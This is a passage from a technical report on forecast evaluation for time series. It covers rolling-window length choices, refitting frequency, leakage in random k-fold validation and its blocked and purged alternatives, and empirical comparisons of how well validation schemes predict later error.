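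Consider two regressions, with errors in units of the noise variance. Method A has 2 coefficients and leaves out something real, which costs it 0.10 however much data it has. Method B has 20 coefficients and leaves nothing out. Estimating coefficients adds roughly the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, so the errors are about:

| Observations | A (2 coefficients) | B (20 coefficients) |
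|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 180 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

A rolling evaluation with $W = 100$ would correctly show that A is better when fitted to 100 observations. A forecaster who then fitted A to 500 observations would have picked the wrong method, because the evaluation tested a different window length. A is the right choice if the forecaster keeps refitting to the latest 100 observations, as in the evaluation.

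Li advises reporting each fit's score against its training size instead of a single average. An expanding window produces this curve automatically, but training size and calendar date increase together, so the curve mixes their effects if the series changes over time. Running the rolling evaluation with several training window lengths over the same test dates separates the two effects.

Drift makes the window harder to choose because complex methods need long windows, which include outdated data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) therefore chooses the model and its window together. Its candidates for forecasting monthly financial returns include a linear model trained on the latest 64 months and random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on either those 64 months or all past months.

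### Trying many window lengths

Testing each method at several window lengths is fairer to complex methods, but it also gives every method more chances to do well by luck. Rossi and Inoue (2012) studied this problem in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*. They list exchange-rate studies that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and observe that researchers commonly report results for only one length. Readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried others.

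Rossi and Inoue simulated series of 200 observations in which neither of two models had a real advantage, and applied standard tests that should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. With one window length fixed in advance, the false-positive rate was close to 5%. Trying every length from 30 to 170 and reporting the most significant result raised it to between 17.5% and 25%, depending on the test. Trying only five lengths (20, 40, 80, 120 and 160) still gave 13% to 15%. Five independent tests would have given 23%, but the rate was lower because forecasts from different windows share much of their data. The problem remains in very large samples, where the false-positive rate for a standard comparison of two models reached 26%.

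Their remedy is to compute the test statistic at every window length from 15% to 85% of the sample, take either the largest value or the average, and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search. For a two-sided comparison at the 5% level, the largest statistic must exceed 2.75, compared with 1.96 for a test at a single window length. Giacomini and White's test, which treats the window as part of the method, needs a separate version. In the simulations, the corrected tests gave false positives in 3% to 6% of series.

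Fixing one window length in advance avoids the search but can miss a real difference. In one simulation, a predictor used by only one of the models became more informative after observation 120. A test with a 20-observation window found a difference in 69% of the series, while a test with a 120-observation window found one in 5%, no more often than by chance. The corrected test based on the largest statistic found it in 30%, less often than the 20-observation test but more often than the 120-observation test. The corrected test based on the average found it in only 5%.

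Rossi and Inoue then examined the well-known failure of economic models to forecast exchange rates better than a random walk, which here amounts to the naive forecast. They tested one model based on interest-rate differences and another based on inflation and output, in 17 combinations of model and country. With the 120-month window of an earlier study, 4 of the 17 beat the random walk significantly. Under the test based on the largest statistic, 13 did, and under the test based on the average, 4 did. Most of the gains appeared at short windows, as one would expect if the economic relationships kept changing.

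A significant result from the largest-statistic test shows that a model has an advantage at some window length, but not which length to use next month. A forecaster who doesn't want to choose one can average the forecasts from windows of several lengths, an approach that Rossi and Inoue credit to Pesaran and Timmermann.

### New data without a new fit

When the origin moves forward, a forecaster can use the new data to update a model's input or to refit its parameters. In the one-lag model $\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = \hat{b}\,y_t$, updating the input replaces $y_t$ with the new observation and leaves $\hat{b}$ unchanged. Refitting estimates $\hat{b}$ again from the latest window. Tashman calls these updating and recalibrating. The naive forecast has no parameters to refit, and for a window mean the two are the same operation.

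Refitting a model can take a lot of compute, but feeding it new observations takes almost none. With $T = 1000$, $W = 500$ and one-step forecasts, refitting at every origin takes 500 fits per method. Refitting every 50 steps takes 10 fits and still yields 500 forecasts, because the model keeps receiving new observations between refits. Four methods at five window lengths would need 10,000 fits when refitting at every origin and 200 when refitting every 50 steps.

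The drifting-level example shows how keeping a parameter fixed between refits can make forecasts worse. If the forecaster recomputes the window mean only every $r$ steps and uses the old value in between, the average excess rises by $(r-1)q/2$. For $r = 5$ the increase is 0.02, which hardly matters. For $r = 50$ it is 0.245, which brings the total for the 17-observation window to 0.37, slightly more than the total for a 100-observation window recomputed at every step.

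Most forecasting models lose far less accuracy than this between fits. In the one-lag model, the forecast picks up a drift in the level through $y_t$, even when $\hat{b}$ is months old. The old estimate becomes wrong only when the true coefficient changes, for example from 0.9 to 0.6.

The evaluation should refit models on the same schedule the forecaster will use in practice. A test that refits every day is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be when its owner refits it twice a year.

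### How often global models need refitting

The refitting schedule matters most for global models, which are trained jointly on many series and take a lot of computation to fit. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten of them on two retail datasets, one with 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales (M5) and the other with 15,053 weekly series from online sellers (VN1). The schedules ranged from refitting every week to not refitting at all during a test year.

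Refitting less often barely affected the point forecasts. Even with no refitting for a year, the loss in accuracy was below 5% for almost every model, and on the weekly data some periodic schedules beat refitting every week. Forecasts of a range of outcomes were more sensitive to the schedule, and on the daily data they steadily worsened as refits became rarer, though by no more than about 6%. Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%, but for neural networks on the daily data the saving levelled off at about half.

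Zanotti attributes the result to fairly stable demand in both datasets and warns that it may not carry over to series that drift. The inputs probably helped too. The tree-based and linear models received recent sales and rolling averages at each origin, so their forecasts could follow a change in level without a refit. The 5% is small next to a 75% saving, but it could easily decide a close comparison between two methods if one had been refitted weekly and the other never.

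Zanotti also reports that the best refitting schedule for point forecasts was every three to four weeks on M5 and every eight to ten weeks on VN1. These figures come from comparing ten schedules on the test data, the same kind of search that Rossi and Inoue warn about for window lengths, so they are better read as rough guides.

Two studies by Zanotti add reasons to refit less often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* measured how stable successive forecasts for the same date were on M5, VN1 and 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition. Each refit produces a slightly different model, and refitting less often left the forecasts equally stable or more stable. Stability matters, along with accuracy, to a planner who has already ordered stock. *The cost of ensembling* looked at averages of several models, all of which must be retrained at each refit. Refitting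 less often again led to little loss of accuracy, particularly for point forecasts, and averages of only two or three models were often close to the best.

A fixed schedule refits the model whether or not anything has changed, so some forecasters refit only when a monitor detects drift. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested this on forecasts of computing capacity. This approach needed about half as many refits as a monthly schedule and was often more accurate. But for one machine's series, monthly refitting had substantially lower errors in most test periods, so a detector that works on average can still fail on a particular series.

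Refitting can also mean choosing a new type of model, for instance adding a seasonal component, which costs more than estimating new parameters. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified*, proposes searching for a new type when the expected loss from keeping the current one exceeds the cost of the search. The expected loss is the probability that the current type is inadequate, times the loss per period, times the number of periods affected. With a 20% probability and a loss of $500 a month over 12 months, the expected loss is $1,200, so a search that costs $1,000 is worth doing.

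Katz tested several triggers for a new model search on all 47,982 monthly series from M4, using exponential smoothing models. Searching on a fixed schedule that needed little computation did as well as searching at every review. A classical monitor of recent forecast errors was no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches. A trigger that needed more computation, because it compared the current model with 12 alternatives on held-out data, beat its matching schedule. In one version, the gain 18 months ahead was 0.4% and highly significant, with a $t$ statistic of 9.

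## Why random k-fold validation can mislead on time series, and when it does not

Random k-fold validation, the standard procedure in machine learning, makes fuller use of a series than rolling-origin evaluation does. It splits the observations at random into $k$ groups, called folds, and tests the method on each fold after training it on the others, so every observation is used for both training and testing. With three years of daily data and five folds, each fit trains on 876 of the 1,095 days, and the five fits together test the method on all 1,095. Rolling-origin evaluation with a one-year training window and daily refitting tests each method on only 730 days and needs 730 fits.

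To apply random k-fold validation to a forecasting model, the analyst first turns the series into a table. If the model uses $p$ lags, each row holds $p$ consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. Shuffling the rows keeps each row's inputs before its target, but the training set now includes rows from later dates than the test row. This causes two problems. Rows close in time to a test row can carry information about its outcome, and rows from a later period can expose the method to conditions that no forecaster knew about at the time.

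### Information from neighbouring days

For a random walk whose steps have variance $\sigma^2$, the naive forecast is the best possible one-step forecast, with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. Suppose a shuffled split puts day $t$ in the test fold and the days on either side in the training set. The average of those two days differs from $y_t$ by $(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1})/2$, which has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$, so a method that uses this average appears to halve the error of the best possible forecast. With five folds, both neighbours are in the training set for about 64% of test days, and at least one is for 96%.

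A method can benefit from interpolation without being designed for it. If its inputs include the date, or anything that changes slowly with the date, a flexible method can match a test day to nearby training days. Even a model that uses only lags trains on rows that contain test outcomes, because with seven lags, a test day's value is an input in up to seven training rows. Under certain conditions, this overlap does almost no harm.

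### An experiment on pure noise

Li measured the effect of neighbouring days on data that no method can forecast. Li used 3,000 independent random numbers as daily stock returns and set each day's target to the sum of the next 20 returns. The inputs are four weighted averages of past returns, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. One-nearest-neighbour regression forecasts each target by finding the training day with the most similar inputs and copying its target. The score is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, averaged over eight simulated series, and its true value is zero.

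| Test | Correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| 5-fold with contiguous blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous blocks with 20-day gaps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding window, ten test blocks, 20-day gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% of the series, 20-day gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

The false skill in the first row comes from overlapping targets. Neighbouring days have almost the same inputs, so the method often pairs them, and their targets share 19 of 20 returns. The method therefore copies a mostly correct answer, although the inputs have no predictive value. In general, targets $d$ days apart have a correlation of $(20 - d)/20$ for $d$ up to 20, the same formula as for the errors of overlapping multi-step forecasts.

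The shuffled and contiguous versions both train on 80% of the data, including later data, but they differ in how far a test day is from the nearest training day. When the folds are contiguous blocks of 600 days, only about 150 of the 3,000 test days are close enough to a block boundary for their targets to overlap with a training target. The other scores are within two standard errors of zero. The single test on the last 20% of the series has the largest standard error, more than twice that of the 5-fold tests, because it covers the fewest days.

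Li then left out the $g$ days on each side of every test day and trained on all the rest:

| Days left out on each side | Returns shared with the nearest training target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 of 20 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 17 of 20 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 15 of 20 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 13 of 20 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 11 of 20 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 9 of 20 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 7 of 20 | 0.004 |
| 14 | 5 of 20 | 0.000 |

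Leaving out two days on each side of the test day removes about 60% of the false skill, although the targets of the nearest remaining training days still overlap almost completely with the test target. The skill falls faster than the overlap because, once the immediate neighbours are gone, many distant days have inputs about as similar as those of the closest remaining days, so the most similar training day is often a distant one.

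Li also proves a bound on the harm that later training data can do. Let $\delta$ be the distance from a test point to the nearest later training point, and let $M$ be the largest possible loss on one forecast. The later data can change the expected loss at that point by at most $2M\beta(\delta)$, where $\beta(\delta)$ measures how strongly the data up to one date depend on the data from $\delta$ steps later. The bound does not depend on the amount of later data, so one later training point right next to a test point can change the expected loss more than a thousand points far away.

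One-nearest-neighbour regression, the only method Li tested, is close to the worst case because it copies single targets. A less flexible method, such as a linear regression on the same four inputs, should gain less from the same leak. Shuffling can therefore change the ranking of methods, because it favours those that are best at memorising. Choosing the best of many candidates makes the problem worse, because the winner is likely to be the one that gains most from the leak.

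### Training on a later regime

Leaving out neighbouring observations works because dependence usually fades with distance. It doesn't solve the other problem, which can arise even when the observations are independent.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day on average, with independent noise. A competitor opens on day 701 of 1,000, and average sales fall to 80. The analyst tests a regression whose only input is whether the competitor is open. In a shuffled 5-fold test, each fit trains on about 240 of the 300 days with the competitor open, so it estimates the 20-unit drop accurately and its test errors are almost entirely noise. The same regression fitted on day 700 would have had no such days to train on. From day 701 it would have forecast 100 units a day, 20 too many, until the next refit. Leaving the 20 days on either side of each test day out of the training data would not help, because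 at least 259 days with the competitor open would remain.

In Li's terms, k-fold validation shows whether a type of model could have fitted a period, while a test in time order shows whether it could have forecast that period. For a forecaster on day 1,000 who expects no further changes, the k-fold score is the better estimate of future error, because the errors caused by the surprise are in the past. But if another competitor might open, the analyst needs a test in time order, because only that shows how badly each method fails after a change and how quickly it recovers.

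Real series often change gradually as well as suddenly. Schnaubelt (2019) suggests in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* that this is one reason k-fold validation does well on simulated stationary series and less well on real ones.

### Blocked folds, gaps and purging

The simplest fix is to use blocked k-fold validation, which skips the shuffling and makes each fold one unbroken stretch of the series, as in the second row of Li's results. This limits the leak from neighbouring days to the block boundaries and needs no extra computation. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, recommend it as the standard procedure.

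A more thorough fix also leaves a gap around the test data. In h-block validation, which Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed in 1994, the analyst tests on one observation at a time and leaves the $h$ observations on either side of it out of the training data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes essentially the same procedure for tuning machine-learning models whose errors are correlated.

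Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection*, extended h-block validation to hv-block validation. The test set is a block of $2v + 1$ observations, again with $h$ left out on either side, and the block moves forward one observation at a time. Schnaubelt reports that Racine showed h-block validation to be inconsistent and made the change for that reason. A selection procedure is consistent if its probability of choosing the model with the best predictive ability approaches one as the series grows. Racine presented hv-block validation as consistent for any stationary series.

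That claim is now in doubt. According to Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, Racine relied on the test blocks forming a balanced incomplete block design, in which every observation appears in the same number of test sets and every pair of observations appears together equally often. Moving blocks do not have this property. With 1,000 observations and blocks of 101, the first observation is in one test block and the 500th is in 101, while two observations more than 100 steps apart never share a block. Zheng concludes that the consistency of hv-block validation is an open question. This matters more to theorists than to most forecasters, since the gap still removes the test block's neighbours from the training data.

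An analyst can also keep the shuffled folds and delete every training row that is close to a test row. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, warn that this may leave too little data to fit the model properly. With 1,000 rows and five shuffled folds, deleting the training rows within five steps of any test row leaves about 85 of the 800, and deleting those within 20 steps leaves practically none.

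The table compares the other schemes for 1,000 rows with a gap of $h = 20$ and, for the hv-block version, $v = 50$. The training-row counts apply to test data away from the ends of the series.

| Scheme | Fits per method | Training rows per fit | Test rows within 20 steps of a training row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 5 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Blocked 5-fold | 5 | 800 | 160 |
| Blocked 5-fold with gaps | 5 | 760 | 0 |
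| h-block | 1,000 | 959 | 0 |
| hv-block | 900 | 859 | 0 |

Blocked 5-fold validation with gaps removes the same neighbours as the two schemes that need more computation, and it uses a tiny fraction of the computation. All five schemes train on later data, so none of them keeps later regimes out of the training data. In the shop example, the blocked test of days 601 to 800 trains on days 801 to 1,000, when the competitor was already open.

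In finance, analysts usually call these gaps purging and embargo, terms that Li traces to Marcos López de Prado. Purging deletes the training rows whose targets overlap with the test targets. If each target covers the next 20 days, purging deletes the 20 rows before a test block because their targets include returns from the test period. An embargo also deletes some rows after the test block, because values in the test period can influence the days that follow.

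Purging is also needed when the test keeps the time order, because the targets of the latest rows are still unknown at the forecast origin. This is why Li's expanding-window test had a 20-day gap.

The right width for the gap depends on how quickly dependence in the series fades. If dependence falls with distance $d$ in proportion to $e^{-d/\tau}$, a gap of $3\tau$ cuts Li's bound on the harm by 95%. Li recommends a gap equal to the length of the target plus two or three times $\tau$. This removes only a small share of a long daily series. But with 120 months of data, 12-month targets and $\tau = 6$, purging 12 months before the test block and removing 30 after it leaves 54 of the 96 training months in the middle fold. If dependence fades very slowly, a wide enough gap would leave too little data for training.

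Another variant, combinatorial purged validation, tests on every combination of a fixed number of blocks. With six blocks tested two at a time, there are 15 splits and each block is tested in five of them, so the analyst can assemble five complete sets of test forecasts. The spread in their scores shows how much a method's score depends on the choice of training data, but not how the method would have done in a different history, because all five sets cover the same outcomes.

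### When shuffling is harmless

Random k-fold validation is still valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors, as Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*. A purely autoregressive model takes only past values of the series as inputs. It can be a linear autoregression, or a neural network or decision tree trained on lags.

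The argument is easiest to follow by splitting up the error on one test row. Write the outcome as $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the best possible forecast from the past and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable remainder, with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\tilde\mu_t$ be the forecast from a model fitted without row $t$. The squared error is

$$(y_t - \tilde\mu_t)^2 = \varepsilon_t^2 + 2\varepsilon_t(\mu_t - \tilde\mu_t) + (\mu_t - \tilde\mu_t)^2$$

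The first term averages $\sigma^2$ for every method, so it does not affect the ranking. The last term is the squared distance between the fitted forecast and the best one, which is what the analyst wants to compare. The middle term causes trouble when the training rows contain information about $\varepsilon_t$. The fitted forecast then leans towards the outcome, which makes the middle term negative on average and the measured error too low.

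If the errors are uncorrelated, the neighbouring rows should contain no usable information about $\varepsilon_t$. The middle term then averages about zero, and leaving out a row in the middle of the series is as fair a test of the model as using a new one. For these models, it makes no difference that the test fills in missing values instead of forecasting future ones, because the forecast for a row depends only on that row's lags and the fitted parameters. In a stationary series, the same parameters are right for every date.

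The errors are uncorrelated if the model has enough lags. If it has too few, part of the pattern stays in the errors, and neighbouring errors are then correlated. Extra lags do not cause this problem, because the larger model still contains the right one as a special case. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a software package for regularised regression, concludes that k-fold validation is suitable for autoregressions that overfit, provided nothing else is badly wrong with them. In a subsection of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Bergmeir likewise notes that the result holds especially for overfitting models. This is convenient because overfitting is the usual reason for running k-fold validation.

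Bergmeir and colleagues checked the argument by simulation. They generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes: one in which each value depends on the previous three, one in which it depends on the previous random shock, and a seasonal one with a 12-step cycle. K-fold validation estimated the true forecast error more accurately than a test on the end of the series, and compared well with the version that deletes training rows near the test rows. Cerqueira and colleagues, summarising the simulation, add that the model must be correctly specified. They also object that such studies gave k-fold validation an unfair advantage, because it averaged over several folds while the competing test used a single origin. The simulation is therefore good evidence that k-fold beats a fixed-origin test on short stationary series, but weaker evidence that it beats a rolling one.

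Random k-fold validation can underestimate forecast error when the model is misspecified. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, but the model has no lags and always forecasts the average of its training data. With 200 observations, shuffled 5-fold validation gives an expected squared error of 0.92 times the variance of the series. The expected error when forecasting the next value from all 200 is 1.00 times the variance, so the k-fold score is 8% too low. This happens because the training average includes neighbours on both sides of each test value, which pull it towards that value, while a real forecast has neighbours on one side only.

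The correct one-lag model has an error of about 0.19 on the same scale, so the ranking does not change here. If the models' errors were closer, underestimating the error of the model with too few lags by 8% could change the ranking.

### Limits of the argument

In *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, Lusompa (2025) objects that uncorrelated errors are not quite enough to make random k-fold validation unbiased. Bergmeir and colleagues assume that the middle term in the formula is approximately zero and analyse only the last term. Lusompa shows that the middle term is generally not zero in a finite sample, even if the model is exactly right and each error has mean zero given all earlier ones. In a series with one lag, a shock on day $t$ affects every later value. The training set includes later values, so the fitted coefficient also depends on $\varepsilon_t$.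 The size of the bias can differ between models, so it can change their ranking.

The exception is the last observation in the series. When it is the test row, every training row is earlier, so the middle term is exactly zero on average. The same is true at every origin of a rolling evaluation.

The objection is correct, but it may not matter much in practice. The bias vanishes as the series gets longer, and Lusompa gives no example of its size. Lusompa suggests the block methods for analysts who have a short series and are worried about the bias. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, make the related point that large-sample theory supports both ordinary k-fold validation and the special versions for time series, but does not account for how much the scores vary by chance in small samples.

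The more serious limits come from the conditions of the result. Forecasts more than one step ahead generally break the condition that errors are uncorrelated, because neighbouring forecasts share shocks. A model that directly forecasts a week ahead has correlated errors however many lags it includes. Li's experiment is an extreme case, with 20-step targets and a method that can copy them. K-fold validation of models that directly forecast $h$ steps ahead should use blocks, with a gap of at least $h - 1$ rows between training and validation data.

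The result also does not cover models with other inputs, such as prices, weather or the date, or models that must process a series in order. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that standard implementations of exponential smoothing cannot handle the gaps that random folds leave in the data, and that recurrent neural networks have the same problem because they carry an internal state from one step to the next. Rolling-origin evaluation is the only practical choice for these sequential methods. If one of them is among the candidates, every candidate needs a rolling test, because scores from different tests are not comparable.

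The harm from shuffled k-fold validation on serially dependent data depends on how well a method can exploit the dependence. A one-step autoregression with uncorrelated errors can barely exploit it, so Li's advice against shuffled k-fold on any such data is too broad. One of Li's own theorems allows for this exception.

### Checking the residuals

An analyst cannot know in advance whether a model has enough lags, but can check whether its errors look uncorrelated. The usual check is the Ljung–Box test. If $r_k$ is the correlation between residuals $k$ steps apart and there are $n$ residuals, the test statistic is

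$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

A large $Q$ means that the first $m$ correlations are jointly larger than chance would explain. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend running the test on out-of-sample residuals. If it finds correlation, the k-fold score is probably too low, and the model needs more lags or another improvement anyway.

The R function `CVar` in the forecast package runs k-fold validation on a neural network autoregression and reports the Ljung–Box result. In the function's manual page, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman tell users to discard the k-fold errors if the test is significant. The function shuffles by default but has an option for blocked folds. It supports only this type of model, so for anything else the analyst has to run the validation and the test separately.

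Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, and the result depends heavily on $m$. Suppose 200 residuals have a correlation of 0.2 at one step and no true correlation beyond that. This correlation contributes 8.1 to $Q$, well above the 5% threshold of 3.8 for $m = 1$. With 24 lags, the default in `CVar`, the other 23 add about 23 by chance. The total of about 31 is below the threshold of 36.4, so the test will usually miss the problem. Running the test with a small $m$ as well is worthwhile, as is using an $m$ that covers one full season if the data are seasonal.

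The test also can't detect the problem of later regimes. In the shop example, the residuals are independent noise and pass at any $m$, but the k-fold score does not reflect the weeks when the forecasts would have been 20 units too high. The analyst has to judge separately whether the series is close enough to stationary. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that analysts can first remove a regular trend or seasonal pattern, then apply k-fold validation to the stationary remainder. This works only if the pattern is regular, since a break in the trend would remain in the data.

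They generally advise using rolling-origin evaluation unless the series is short. With 60 months of data and 12 lags, a 36-month rolling window gives 24 training rows and 24 test outcomes. Shuffled 5-fold validation trains on about 38 rows per fold and tests on all 48 across the folds. With so little data, having twice as many test outcomes may justify a small bias.

On longer series, an analyst can combine k-fold validation with rolling-origin evaluation. At each origin, the analyst uses k-fold validation inside the training window to choose settings such as the number of lags, then scores the forecasts beyond the origin. The choice uses no data from after the origin. If the shuffled folds favour a bad setting, the forecasts and the rolling score both get worse.

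## Which validation scheme best predicts later error

Several groups of researchers have measured how closely k-fold validation, rolling windows and other schemes predict a method's later error. They all divide each series into an early and a late part. Each validation scheme uses only the early part, splitting it into training and test data to estimate the method's error. The researchers then refit the method to the whole early part, forecast the late part and record the actual error.

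Let $\hat{L}$ be a scheme's estimate of the error and $L$ the later error. The scheme was optimistic if $\hat{L} - L$ is negative and pessimistic if it is positive, and $|\hat{L} - L|$ is how far off it was. Suppose a series has 3,000 values. On the first 2,100, shuffled 10-fold validation gives an RMSE of 4.6 and a rolling window gives 5.3. The refitted method then has an RMSE of 5.0 on the last 900. The differences are −0.4 and +0.3, so the rolling window's estimate was closer on this series.

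A comparison on one series is weak evidence, because the later error is measured on a single stretch of history. An unusually calm final year would make every scheme that tends to overestimate error look worse than it is. The studies therefore average over dozens of real series or thousands of simulated ones.

### Tests on real series

Bergmeir and Benítez ran an early study of this kind in 2012, which is reprinted in Bergmeir's doctoral thesis, *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (2013). They used 80 simulated series and 29 real ones, such as traffic through tunnels and late arrivals at airports, and withheld the last 20% of each. On the first 80%, they used six validation schemes to choose the settings of four methods and estimate their errors. According to Schnaubelt, k-fold validation did no practical harm, and its estimates were more robust than those from a test on the last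 block of that first 80%.

Bergmeir and Benítez dropped every real series that failed a stationarity test, so their study could not show how k-fold validation performs on non-stationary series, where they expected it to do badly. The main alternative to k-fold, last-block validation, was also at a disadvantage because it used only one origin.

Cerqueira and colleagues addressed both limits in a 2019 study, published in a journal in 2020. They compared 11 schemes on 62 real series of 949 to 3,000 values each, mostly hourly or daily. After differencing the series that had a trend, they used a statistical test to class 31 series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. They applied each scheme to the first 70% of a series to estimate the error, then measured the actual error on the last 30%. They forecast with Cubist, a rule-based regression program, and reached similar conclusions with a lasso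 regression and a random forest.

Four of the 11 schemes were k-fold variants: shuffled, blocked, and each of these with the neighbours of the test data removed. The other seven kept the dates in order. One was a single holdout that trained on the first 70% of the early part and tested on the rest. Another repeated a holdout at ten random origins. Three moved forward block by block, and two moved one observation at a time, one with an expanding window and one with a rolling window.

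Shuffled k-fold validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series, ahead of the repeated holdout. On the 31 non-stationary series, it was among the worst, and the two holdout schemes were the best. Over all 62 series, the repeated holdout came first. The k-fold variants tended to understate the later error, while the schemes that kept the dates in order tended to overstate it. Those schemes train on less data than the final fit, which would produce this overstatement through learning-curve bias.

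Repeated holdout, the scheme that best predicted later error, is close to the main case in this report. Each repetition picks a random origin, trains on a window before it that covers 60% of the early part of the series, and tests on the next 10%. For a series of 3,000 values, the early part has 2,100, so the training window has 1,260 values, the test block has 210, and the origin falls between 1,260 and 1,890. Like the main case, it uses a fixed-length window, but it has ten random origins instead of hundreds of successive ones and does not refit the model inside the test block.

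The rolling window that advances one step at a time ranked behind both holdout schemes over the 62 series. On the stationary series, it ranked behind shuffled k-fold and the repeated holdout. Cerqueira and colleagues also fitted a decision tree that predicts the best scheme from features of the series. Its prediction is a holdout scheme in most branches, but the one-step rolling window in at least one.

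The study's design may explain part of this ranking. The researchers measured the actual error of a method that they fitted once and then used unchanged for up to 900 forecasts. A holdout also fits once and tests on a long block, so its estimate reflects some of the accuracy lost as the fit ages. The one-step scheme tests on each new observation and then trains on it, so it estimates the error of a forecaster who refits at every step, but the study compared that estimate with the error of one who never refits. The ranking is therefore not evidence that a holdout would predict the error better for an analyst who does refit at every step.

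The 62 series are also limited in variety. Nine of the 31 stationary ones are share prices of aerospace companies from 1988 to 1991, and ten of the 31 non-stationary ones are air-quality readings from a single Italian city. The journal version used a larger collection of 174 real series. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) reports that shuffled k-fold validation was the worst estimator of error on these.

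### Whether the models were to blame

Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in this comparison did not handle non-stationarity. Such models tend to have correlated errors, which make k-fold scores unreliable. On this view, the comparison confirms the known result that k-fold fails for badly specified models, but does not show that non-stationarity itself makes k-fold fail.

Suppose an analyst uses a decision tree to forecast sales that grow by one unit a day. A tree forecasts averages of its training outcomes, so it cannot forecast a value above the highest of them. Fifty days after the fit, its forecasts are at least 50 units too low, apart from noise. Shuffled k-fold validation does not reveal this, because nearly every test day lies between two training days. If the analyst trains the tree on daily changes instead and adds each forecast change to the last value, the tree can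 follow the trend, and k-fold validation and a test in time order should give similar error estimates.

The objection is stronger for changes in variance or in the strength of the autocorrelation than for trends. Cerqueira and colleagues list 33 of the 62 series as differenced to remove a trend, which is the remedy in the example, but differencing does not remove the other two kinds of change.

Analysts validate a model partly to find out whether it captures the patterns in the series. If k-fold validation is accurate only for models that do, analysts cannot use it to detect the ones that don't. Checking the residuals for correlation would identify some of these models, but a test in time order measures their forecast error directly.

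### Series that change at a known rate

Schnaubelt's 2019 study helps to separate errors caused by a bad model from errors caused by a changing series, because it simulated the changes. Each simulated series had 10,000 values and followed an autoregression with one to five lags. The forecasting models always received five lags, so they had every lag that mattered. Some series had a constant mean, coefficients and variance, while in others one of these changed over time. Schnaubelt held out the last 20% of each series and ran 1,000 simulations of each type.

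The table shows the typical gap between the estimated and later error of a linear regression, calculated as the square root of the mean squared gap that Schnaubelt reports. The gaps are in percentage points of unexplained variance, the share of the series' variation that the forecasts miss. The rolling window covers 3,200 values and moves forward 480 at a time, which gives ten origins.

| What changes | Shuffled 10-fold | Blocked 10-fold | Rolling window | Expanding window | Expanding, tested on all later data | Last 10% only |
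|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean, in random jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients, shrinking by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients, in a cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Coefficients, in random jumps | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

When nothing changes, the choice of scheme hardly matters, except that a single test on the last 10% is noisier. Shuffled k-fold is the worst scheme in three of the four other rows. Blocking the folds removes most of its disadvantage when the mean jumps, but little when the coefficients change. The k-fold schemes do slightly better than the others in the cyclical row because the early conditions recur.

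The rolling and expanding windows have almost the same results throughout the table. They differ more for models that need a lot of data. With a random forest on the unchanging series, the typical gap was 2.6 points for the rolling window and 2.2 for the expanding one. The random forest had the steepest learning curve of the three models in the study, so training it on 3,200 values gave a poorer estimate of its performance with 8,000.

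Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a series with one lag. Leaving out a small correction, the share of variance that the forecasts explain is

$$R^2 \approx \varphi_v^2 - (\varphi_v - \varphi_t)^2 - \frac{1 - \varphi_t^2}{n}$$

where $\varphi_v$ is the true coefficient on the tested date, $\varphi_t$ is the coefficient at the middle of the training window, and $n$ is the number of training values. The first term is what a forecaster who knew the current coefficient could explain. The second is the cost of an outdated coefficient, and the third is the cost of estimating it from limited data. The last two terms are the trade-off behind the choice of window length.

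The first term alone can make a scheme optimistic. Suppose the coefficient starts at 0.9 and shrinks steadily by 10% over the series. Even a forecaster who always knows the current coefficient leaves 32.9% of the variance unexplained in the last fifth of the series. That share is 25.3% over the whole early part, which k-fold validation tests, 27.8% over the dates that the rolling window tests, and 30.8% over the last tenth of the early part. K-fold validation is the most optimistic here, even without leakage, because it gives the most weight to old dates, when the series was easier to forecast.

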